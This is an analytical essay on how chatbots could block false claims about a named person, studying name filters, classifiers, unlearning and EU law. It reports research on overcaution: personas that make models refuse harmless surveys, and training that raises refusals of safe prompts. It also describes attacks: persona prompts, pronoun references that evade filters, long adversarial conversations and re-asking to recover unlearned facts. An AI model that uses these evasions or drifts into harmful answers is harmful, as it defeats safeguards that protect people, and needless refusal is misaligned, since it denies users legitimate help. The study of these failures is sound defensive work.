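Chat training gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters move away from this character. They had the models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activation in these roles from the average activation of the default assistant. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

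When prompts told the models to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests, 65.3–88.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. Without the character, 0.5–4.5% were harmful.

Models also drifted when nobody assigned them a character. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. How close a model stayed depended mostly on the user's latest message, so length alone does not explain the drift. Some of the messages that caused drift asked the model to write in a particular voice. A long discussion of Norhaven's budget would therefore probably keep the model near its default character, but a request for a monologue in the mayor's voice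 might move it away.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum *τ* for the projection of each activation *h* onto the axis *v*:

*h*′ = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

If *τ* is 5, the formula raises a projection of 2 to 5 by adding 3*v* and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. Applying the formula at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. The models had no reasoning training, and the users were simulated.

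Keeping the model in its default assistant character would not be enough to protect Ilse Varga, because its answers in that character included the claim that she took bribes. Staying in character helps only if the company has also trained the model to refuse questions about her.

### Personas that cause refusals

A persona can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes and to answer a survey about its view of the world in that role. It rejected the role in all 173 recorded runs, although the survey items were harmless, such as whether the world seems safe. A model with a block on the mayor might similarly refuse to play her in a scene about road repairs.

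The largest of these studies suggests that personas matter less than the choice of model. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open-weight models with 15 personas, three tasks and nine wordings. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is and how offensive it is. The researchers estimated how each factor changes the odds of a refusal (refusals divided by other answers). This table converts some of their largest estimates into ratios.

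| Factor | Comparison | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.2 3B | About 11,000 |
| Task | Offensiveness and sentence logic | 64 |
| Persona | A Black person and an atheist | 14 |
| Wording | Free answer and label only | 7 |

A separate measure of each factor's influence gave the same order. Personas still had large effects in some models. On the offensiveness task, adding one raised refusals by 14 percentage points in Llama 3 8B and 17 in Qwen1.5 32B. Newer Llama and Qwen models rarely refused, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models.

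The prompts asked how, for example, a Muslim person would classify a text, which is not quite role-play. A model might decline in order to avoid stereotyping. None of the personas was a named person.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found the opposite effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The task was to divide points between members of two groups. In one version, the model refused 23.8% of the time without a persona, 2.5% with an agreeable one and 1.9% with a disagreeable one. Since opposite personas had almost the same effect, having any persona may have mattered more than which one, but Bose tested only these two.

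### When "she" replaces the name

Suppose the company wants to avoid over-blocking, so it checks each message separately and blocks only questions about the mayor's conduct. A user asks how many people live in Norhaven, where Ilse Varga is mayor. In the next messages, the user asks which firms won the town's building contracts and how much the town paid. The user's last message is "Did she keep any of the money?"

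Each message looks harmless on its own. The first contains the name but asks about the population, and the last asks about misconduct but names neither the mayor nor the town. Different checks would handle that last message differently:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Text filter on the latest message | Finds no match |
| Classifier on the latest message | Cannot tell who "she" is |
| Text filter on the whole conversation | Finds the name, but would also stop every later message on any subject |
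| Classifier on the whole conversation | Can connect "she" with the mayor and "the money" with the contracts |
| Text filter on the answer | Finds no match if the answer also says "she" |

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can still make mistakes. If the user had also mentioned a female treasurer, the classifier might block a question about the treasurer or miss one about the mayor.

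The chatbot's model normally receives the earlier messages too, and attention can carry information from "Ilse Varga" in the first message to "she" in the last. A model trained to refuse questions about Varga could therefore still refuse when the question uses only the pronoun. But a model trained only on single questions, like Liu and colleagues' model, would have had little training on this case.

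*CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of reference in harmful requests, using 1,400 questions whose harmful meaning depends on earlier turns. The attack success rate ranged from 13.9% against Mistral 7B to 56% against Llama 2 7B. These models are old, and the questions were not about protected people.

### Refusal rates over several turns

A longer conversation also gives a refusal more chances to fail. If each answer leaks with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

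P(at least one leak in *n* answers) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a leak rate of 5%, the chance of at least one leak in ten answers is about 40%.

In *TAF-MED* (2026), a benchmark of three-turn medical conversations, 26.4% of answers were unsafe on the first turn, 63.0% on the second and 53.1% on the third. If these failures were independent, 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe answer. The actual figure was 71.6%, so the failures cluster in certain models or conversations. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical benchmark, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns.

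Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, studied much longer exchanges. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful aims. A safety classifier labelled every answer, and the table gives the percentage labelled safe.

| Model and subject | 1st answer | 6th answer | 51st answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical advice | 90 | 46 | 28 |
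| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical advice | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical advice | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The answers became less safe over time even though the simulated user's messages generally became safer, so more openly harmful requests cannot explain the decline. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions, which stay in the conversation, make further ones more likely. The conversations continued after the first unsafe answer, which would strengthen this effect. The study used only two harmful requests, so it shows that refusals can weaken during a conversation but not how often this happens.

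Adding turns to a conversation does not always weaken refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on harmful tasks over one turn and over several. Four refused more over several turns and four refused less, with an average difference of 6.3 percentage points. The single-turn and multi-turn tests also used different prompt formats, which may account for some of the difference. The models were working through tasks without a user pressing them to comply, which suggests that pressure from the user matters more than the number of turns.

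A firm refusal at the start does not reliably predict a safe conversation either. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that conversations ended with similar harmfulness scores whether the model had first refused or partly complied. However, in the study's statistical model, safety on the first turn did predict safety over the whole conversation.

### Checks on the whole conversation

Some defences look for patterns that only appear across several messages. *THRD* (2026) describes one that reads the conversation in order and checks for role-play set-ups, increasingly sensitive subjects and steps towards a harmful aim. In the mayor's case, such a check would also need to track who each pronoun refers to, because questions about building contracts are not suspicious in themselves.

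Some of these checks work much better than others. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared detectors on conversations written by people, measuring the probability that a detector scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, the study's own detector 0.919 and Qwen3Guard 0.997.

Training a model to resist attacks over several turns can also make it refuse more safe prompts. *TRACE* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B this way. At the mildest setting, attacks succeeded 31.32% of the time and the model refused 12.15% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 5.48% before training. At the strictest setting, attacks succeeded 23.63% of the time, but the model refused 47.52% of the safe prompts.

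### Dialogue and unlearned people

The closest evidence about real people comes from research on unlearning. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tried to remove what Llama 3.1 8B had learned about people such as Taylor Swift. Unlearning reduced how often direct questions recovered information about them by 83%, from 77.14% to 12.86%. For prompts written in the style of a conversation with several turns, the rate fell by only 44%, from 41.85% to 23.50%.

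With four other unlearning methods, recovery rates on these conversational prompts were higher than the original model's, which may mean the measure is noisy. Mahmood and colleagues measured what the model revealed, not whether it refused, so their figures do not measure how often a refusal would hold.

A user can also ask a model to think again. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, made Llama 3 8B unlearn hazardous biology, which reduced its score on multiple-choice questions to 25%, no better than guessing. When they asked it to reconsider, without telling it whether it had been right, the score rose to 41% if the unlearning method was gradient ascent and 48% if it was negative preference optimisation. With a method that disrupts the activations, the score stayed at 27%, but that model rarely changed its answers.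 If facts about people behave the same way, a chatbot that first says it has no information about Ilse Varga might produce the bribery story when the user asks, "Are you sure?"

### False claims inside fiction

If the chatbot writes the interview scene and the fictional mayor confesses, that is not necessarily a leak. The scene does not assert that the real Ilse Varga took bribes, and readers who know it is invented have no new reason to believe she did. A false accusation damages her reputation mainly when people believe it, so clearly labelling the scene as fiction can greatly reduce the harm.

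A fiction label protects the mayor only while readers can see it and believe it. Readers would not mistake a story in which she is a dragon for news. A realistic interview in which she confesses, using her real name, town and bribery case, is riskier because someone could copy it without the label and the confession would look like a real quotation. Readers may also assume that a story about a real scandal follows the facts. The model could add to the confusion if the user later asks when the mayor resigned and it answers from the fictional scene as though it were fact.

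A model that reveals a true private fact through a fictional character, such as the mayor's real phone number, discloses it as fully as it would in a plain answer.

Bose's experiment gives a little evidence on how models treat such labels. Telling gpt-oss-120B that the task was a psychology study reduced refusals from 19.4% to 10.0% when the groups were fictional, but raised them from 14.4% to 23.8% when the groups had real-sounding names. These are modest differences in one model, on a task unrelated to defamation.

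A company could refuse all fiction that names the mayor, Ilse Varga, but this would also block satire about her real decisions and a novel whose heroine happens to share her name. A narrower rule would allow such fiction but refuse realistic scenes in which she takes bribes.

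## Covering the person instead of the name

A block on the words "Ilse Varga" applies only to that string of letters. The mayor's complaint is about what people believe about her, and the law on false statements also concerns the person, however she is identified.

### Identifiable without a name

A statement can be defamatory without naming anyone. In English law, and in many systems that grew out of it, the usual question is whether reasonable people who know the claimant would take the words to refer to her. "The mayor of Norhaven took bribes" would easily pass that test.

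The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly defines personal data as information about somebody who can be identified "directly or indirectly". A name is only one of the identifiers it lists, alongside location data and details of a person's economic or social identity. How well a description identifies somebody depends largely on how many people fit it. "The mayor of Norhaven" fits one person, while "a father of three from Trondheim" could fit thousands.

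This definition may change. The European Commission has proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, and the Austrian privacy group noyb warns in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the reform would wreck core principles of the GDPR. The GDPR also may not cover everything a chatbot invents about a real person. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On this view, a plain answer that Varga took bribes would count as personal data, but a story in which she is a dragon probably would not.

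### Orders that cover equivalent content

European courts have already faced the problem of reworded statements. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Austrian Greens in parliament, sued Facebook over a user's comment that insulted and defamed her. In December 2016 a Vienna court ordered the company to stop spreading photos of her accompanied by the same or "equivalent" text. An appeal court upheld the order, but RPC's *Obligations to remove content* explains that Facebook had to act on equivalent text only when somebody had brought it to the company's attention. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the EU's highest court what EU law allows.

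EU law forbids requiring a host, such as a social network, to monitor everything it stores. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) nevertheless permits orders against equivalent content within limits. The message must be essentially unchanged and contain elements that the order specifies. Any differences in wording must be small enough that the host can search with automated tools and need not make its own assessment. An order can apply worldwide if international law allows it.

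Suppose a court made such an order for Ilse Varga. It bans the claim that she took bribes, and it specifies her name, her office and the bribes. The likely results for four sentences are:

| Sentence | Would the order cover it? |
|---|---|
| "Varga took bribes from builders." | Yes |
| "Norhaven's mayor accepted bribes." | Probably, because the order specifies her office |
| "A certain mayor lives very well on her salary." | Probably not, because somebody would have to judge what it implies |
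| "Varga was falsely accused of taking bribes." | No, because the message is different |

A text filter for "Varga" and "bribes" would block the last sentence, which is true and helps her, and miss the second.

IRIS Legal Observations reports that Facebook and digital rights activists criticised the judgment because they considered "equivalent content" a vague concept that could severely restrict free expression. Others welcomed the judgment because it made hosts take more responsibility for illegal content they knew about without obliging them to search everything.

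The judgment may not apply to chatbots, because it concerns companies that store what users post, and a chatbot generates its own text. In August 2026 ChatGPT came under stricter obligations in the EU's Digital Services Act (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). The Commission classified it as a "very large search engine" (Heute, *EU greift durch*, 2026), a different category from a host. A court could still apply the judgment's test to a chatbot, but none appears to have done so.

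### Two complaints against OpenAI

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint didn't name him, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company said that it could filter prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a system that cannot produce accurate results should not generate data about individuals.

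The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then decided in September 2024 that the case was not for Austria alone to handle. The Irish regulator, which supervises OpenAI's European business, passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. noyb's case-tracking page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, listed the case as pending in late 2025.

noyb's other complaint is about a far more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer gave his real home town and the correct number of sons. In its complaint to the Norwegian authority, noyb (2025) asked for an order to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that its answers about him would be accurate. It also suggested a fine. The Irish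 regulator has since taken over this case too, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, with no recorded step since June 2025.

So there is no ruling yet on whether blocking a name satisfies the GDPR's accuracy rule. Other European enforcement offers little guidance. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled Italy's €15 million fine against OpenAI, which Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes as the only final European decision on ChatGPT's launch period. The court had not yet published its reasons. Regulators have had more influence through pressure. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice and let people opt out of the use of their data for training.

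### What OpenAI's removal process covers

OpenAI now accepts removal requests from anyone, with or without a ChatGPT account. Applicants must prove their identity, list the personal details that appear in ChatGPT's answers, link to the relevant chats and explain why the information should be removed. The company then weighs factors such as the person's public role, the age and sensitivity of the information, its effect on their life and whether it comes from an official source, with no single factor deciding the outcome. It considers criminal allegations and information about children separately.

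The bribery story about Ilse Varga is false, which would support her request for removal, but information about a mayor's official conduct tends to stay relevant to the public, which counts against it. OpenAI says it cannot investigate disputed facts itself, so she would need good evidence, ideally a court decision. Holmen would have a much simpler case, as a private person who has never faced a criminal charge.

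OpenAI does not say how it carries out a removal, whether the removal covers misspellings, other languages or descriptions, or how it avoids blocking other people with the same name. An applicant who wants to check the result would have to try many wordings herself.

### Detecting whom a reply is about

A company could use a classifier that estimates whether a text concerns a protected person, however the text refers to her. The best measurements of anything similar come from *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024), which tested four filters on the answers of a Llama 2 model that had learned facts about TOFU's 200 invented authors. Two of the filters were GPT-4 and an ordinary Llama 2, each given a list of names and asked whether the answer contained information about any of those people. The third was Llama 2 with a small classifier trained for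 the task, and the fourth searched for the names as text.

The table converts their results into leaks and over-blocking, both in percent. Over-blocking here is the share of questions about other authors that no longer got a correct answer, so it may include a few ordinary mistakes.

| Filter | Leaks with 2, 10 and 20 protected authors | Over-blocking with 2, 10 and 20 protected authors |
|---|---|---|
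| GPT-4 | 5.0, 2.5, 7.8 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 |
| Llama 2, untrained | 17.5, 0.5, 7.5 | 24.7, 90.1, 78.8 |
| Llama 2, trained classifier | 3, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 7 |
| Name search | 0, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 0 |

When its list held ten names, the untrained Llama 2 filter blocked about nine in ten answers about people who weren't on it. GPT-4 and the trained classifier did much better. The name search did very well, mainly because nearly every TOFU question contains the author's name, and Thaker and colleagues warn that it would rarely work so well elsewhere. They also assumed that users ask ordinary questions and do not try to get around the filter. The figures for two authors are based on only 40 questions, so GPT-4's 5% leak rate represents two leaks.

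A detector for Ilse Varga would need more than her name. The company could give it a short profile with her usual spellings in several scripts, her office and its dates, and her part in the bribery case, then have it read the whole conversation. The dates matter because "the mayor of Norhaven" will refer to somebody else after the next election. Nobody appears to have published leak rates for such a detector on descriptions of real people.

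Such a detector should check both the request and the answer. Thaker and colleagues found that checking answers is useless for multiple-choice questions, because a reply of "B" contains nothing to detect. For example, a user could ask whether Norhaven's mayor (a) exposed the bribes or (b) took them. Checking only requests isn't enough either, because a harmless-looking request can lead to an answer about her. With invented miss rates of 10% for the request check and 20% for the answer check, only 2% of cases would get past both if the errors were independent. The real errors would probably overlap, since an obscure description may defeat both checks. Using both would also cause more wrong blocks than using either alone.

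Checks on prompts can be very accurate on familiar wording. *GUARD* (2025) averages a model's internal activations over the prompt and feeds the result to a small classifier. It reports no errors on the benchmark questions it was built for and low error rates on other sets, including paraphrased and adversarial prompts. A company would also keep receiving removal requests, so *ICCU* (2026) tests Thaker and colleagues' methods in a setting where one filter has to cover everyone removed so far.

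### Training on many ways of referring to someone

A company could also train the refusal on misspellings of the name, versions in other scripts, descriptions of the person and questions that use only "she". The harmless examples should then cover other mayors, including the previous mayor of Norhaven, or the model might learn to refuse anything about mayors.

No study seems to have measured this for refusals about people, but related work shows why testing a single rewording is not enough. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) asks for each fact the model was meant to forget in several ways and counts it as remembered if any version retrieves it. Compared with asking once, this raised accuracy by 31% for an ordinary Llama 3.2 model and by up to 43% after unlearning. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) reports that paraphrased prompts failed to recover facts from its model.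 The two results may be compatible, because a method can withstand a typical paraphrase and still fail against the most effective of many. The worst case matters more for a block, because a determined user can keep trying.

### Removing the person from the model

If unlearning removed a model's knowledge of a person, the wording of the question would not matter. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions that never give the person's name. Each question describes "the subject" by one fact, and the model must choose another fact that is true of the same person. The wrong options are facts about other people of the same gender and a similar generation, so that the model cannot find the answer from pronouns or dates.

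Leaving out the name makes recall harder even without unlearning. For less popular actors, accuracy fell by 20.6 percentage points in GPT-5.4 and by 16.7 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that models often fail to retrieve what they have learned about a little-known person when given a description instead of a name.

Maharjan and Liu then made two small models unlearn Elon Musk. They tested only questions that didn't name him and that the original model had answered correctly after naming him in its reasoning, so both models started at 100%. The last column shows how much knowledge of related subjects the models retained. All figures are percentages.

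| Model and method | Name-free questions still correct | Musk named in the reasoning | Related questions still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, gradient ascent | 58.4 | 93.5 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, gradient difference | 68.8 | 89.6 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, negative preference optimisation | 64.9 | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 38.9 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 40.0 | 2.5 | 52.0 |
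| Llama 3 8B, negative preference optimisation | 35.0 | 36.4 | 36.5 |

Qwen kept most of its ability to answer when the name was left out. Llama lost more of that ability, but it also lost about half or more of its knowledge of related subjects, so the training had damaged the model generally.

Maharjan and Liu conclude that unlearning creates an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model fails direct questions but retains the knowledge. Their results support this best for negative preference optimisation. After the other two methods, Qwen's answers to direct questions overlapped with the correct ones almost as much as before unlearning (0.27 and 0.28, compared with 0.31), so those methods produced less apparent forgetting. Some correct answers will also be lucky guesses, as in any multiple-choice test.

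The results for other people are more worrying for somebody like the mayor. After unlearning, Qwen named popular people in its reasoning at least 74% of the time, so a filter on the reasoning could catch those cases. It never named the less popular people, but still answered 60–90% of the questions about them correctly. It had apparently linked one fact to another without using the name, so a check for names would find nothing.

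Fame affects unlearning and instructions differently. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) tested 15 models and found that they memorise more about people with a larger web presence. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) finds that facts about well-documented public figures are also harder to remove, because they connect to so much else the model has learned and unlearning has to break every link that leads to the person. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, instructions to withhold information worked better for better-known people. A model has to recognise someone to follow an instruction about them.

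Some kinds of fact also survive unlearning better than others. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) examined 15 unlearning set-ups for models that handle images and text, and tried several ways to recover each fact. At least one worked in 41% of cases for date of birth and 32% for address, but 83% for nationality and 100% for gender. Many people share a nationality or gender, so a model can often guess these without remembering the person, whereas dates of birth are much harder to guess. Models that failed to give a person's attribute could sometimes still name the person when given the attribute, while other models showed the reverse pattern.

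### Answering from sources

A chatbot can avoid repeating a false story without refusing, by looking the person up and answering from what it finds. In the best-known example, ChatGPT stopped telling the murder story about Holmen after OpenAI gave it web search, and heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb credits the search. But noyb also suspects that whatever produced the story is still in the model, so the story might return when ChatGPT answers without searching.

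A search could find reports that Ilse Varga exposed the bribery, and the chatbot would then give a true answer, whereas a name block would prevent any answer. Searching would also work when a user describes her without naming her, because an article about "Norhaven's mayor" is likely to include her name. The swimming teacher could still get help with her CV.

But an answer based on search results can still be wrong, because the search may return an old article that repeats the accusation or mix up two people with the same name. Nobody seems to have measured how often retrieval prevents false claims about people who have complained. Retrieval is also the wrong remedy for a person who wants true private information kept out of answers, since a search could easily find it.

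### Why most blocks would be wrong

When the protected person rarely comes up, even an accurate detector will mostly block replies that aren't about them. Suppose a chatbot writes 10 million replies, 200 of them about Ilse Varga, and the detector catches 95% of those 200 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would block 190 replies about her and roughly 10,000 others.

It stops 190 of the 200 and misses 10. It also stops 0.1% of the other 9,999,800, which is about 10,000. The share of blocks that are right is

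*πs* ÷ (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

where *π* is the share of replies about her, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. Here that is 190 ÷ 10,190, or about 1.9%. For half of the blocks to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only one reply in about 53,000. To show with 95% confidence that it was that accurate, the company would have to run it on roughly 158,000 harmless replies without a single wrong flag.

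The 0.1% rate may be too pessimistic. GPT-4 wrongly blocked 0.2% of answers in the smallest test by Thaker and colleagues, but those answers were about other authors in the same dataset. Ordinary traffic consists largely of recipes, code and homework, which are much harder to mistake for the mayor, so the average rate could be far lower. But that average would hide a serious problem, because wrong flags would fall mostly on people who resemble the mayor. The swimming teacher might find that nearly every request containing her own name fails.

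The errors also add up across people. If 1,000 people each had a detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of replies, and the errors were independent, 63% of replies would trigger at least one detector.

A second, more careful check on the flagged replies would help a great deal. Suppose it confirms 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the wrong ones:

| | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are right | Leaks |
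|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 190 | about 10,000 | 1.9% | 10 |
| Two checks | about 180 | about 100 | 64% | about 20 |

This assumes the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. The company could also make wrong flags less harmful by having flags trigger a web search instead of a refusal. Most of the 10,000 users would then get a slightly slower answer and might never notice.

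### How wide a block should be

The case for wide blocks is strongest for people like Holmen. He has no public role, so the public loses almost nothing if a chatbot declines to discuss him, and a neighbour who believes the story could do him real harm. He told noyb that some people think there is "no smoke without fire". A block would do little to protect him if it failed when somebody asked about "that father in Trondheim".

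Techdirt's Mike Masnick takes the opposite view. He argues that blocking names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats, but that it cannot last as complaints grow and rewards whoever complains loudest. He would instead hold users responsible for publishing a chatbot's output without checking it. That is reasonable when a newspaper prints a crime the chatbot invented, but less convincing for private use, because an employer who asks about a job applicant and quietly rejects him has published nothing.

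Public officials are a harder case. A wide block on Ilse Varga would stop reporters and voters from asking how she awarded building contracts, and it would hide that she exposed the bribery. A corrupt mayor could request the same protection to keep true reports out of answers. For officials, it seems better to block only the false claim, much as the order against Facebook targeted a particular message. The detector would then have to distinguish "she took bribes" from "she was falsely accused of taking bribes", and the company would have to decide which is true.
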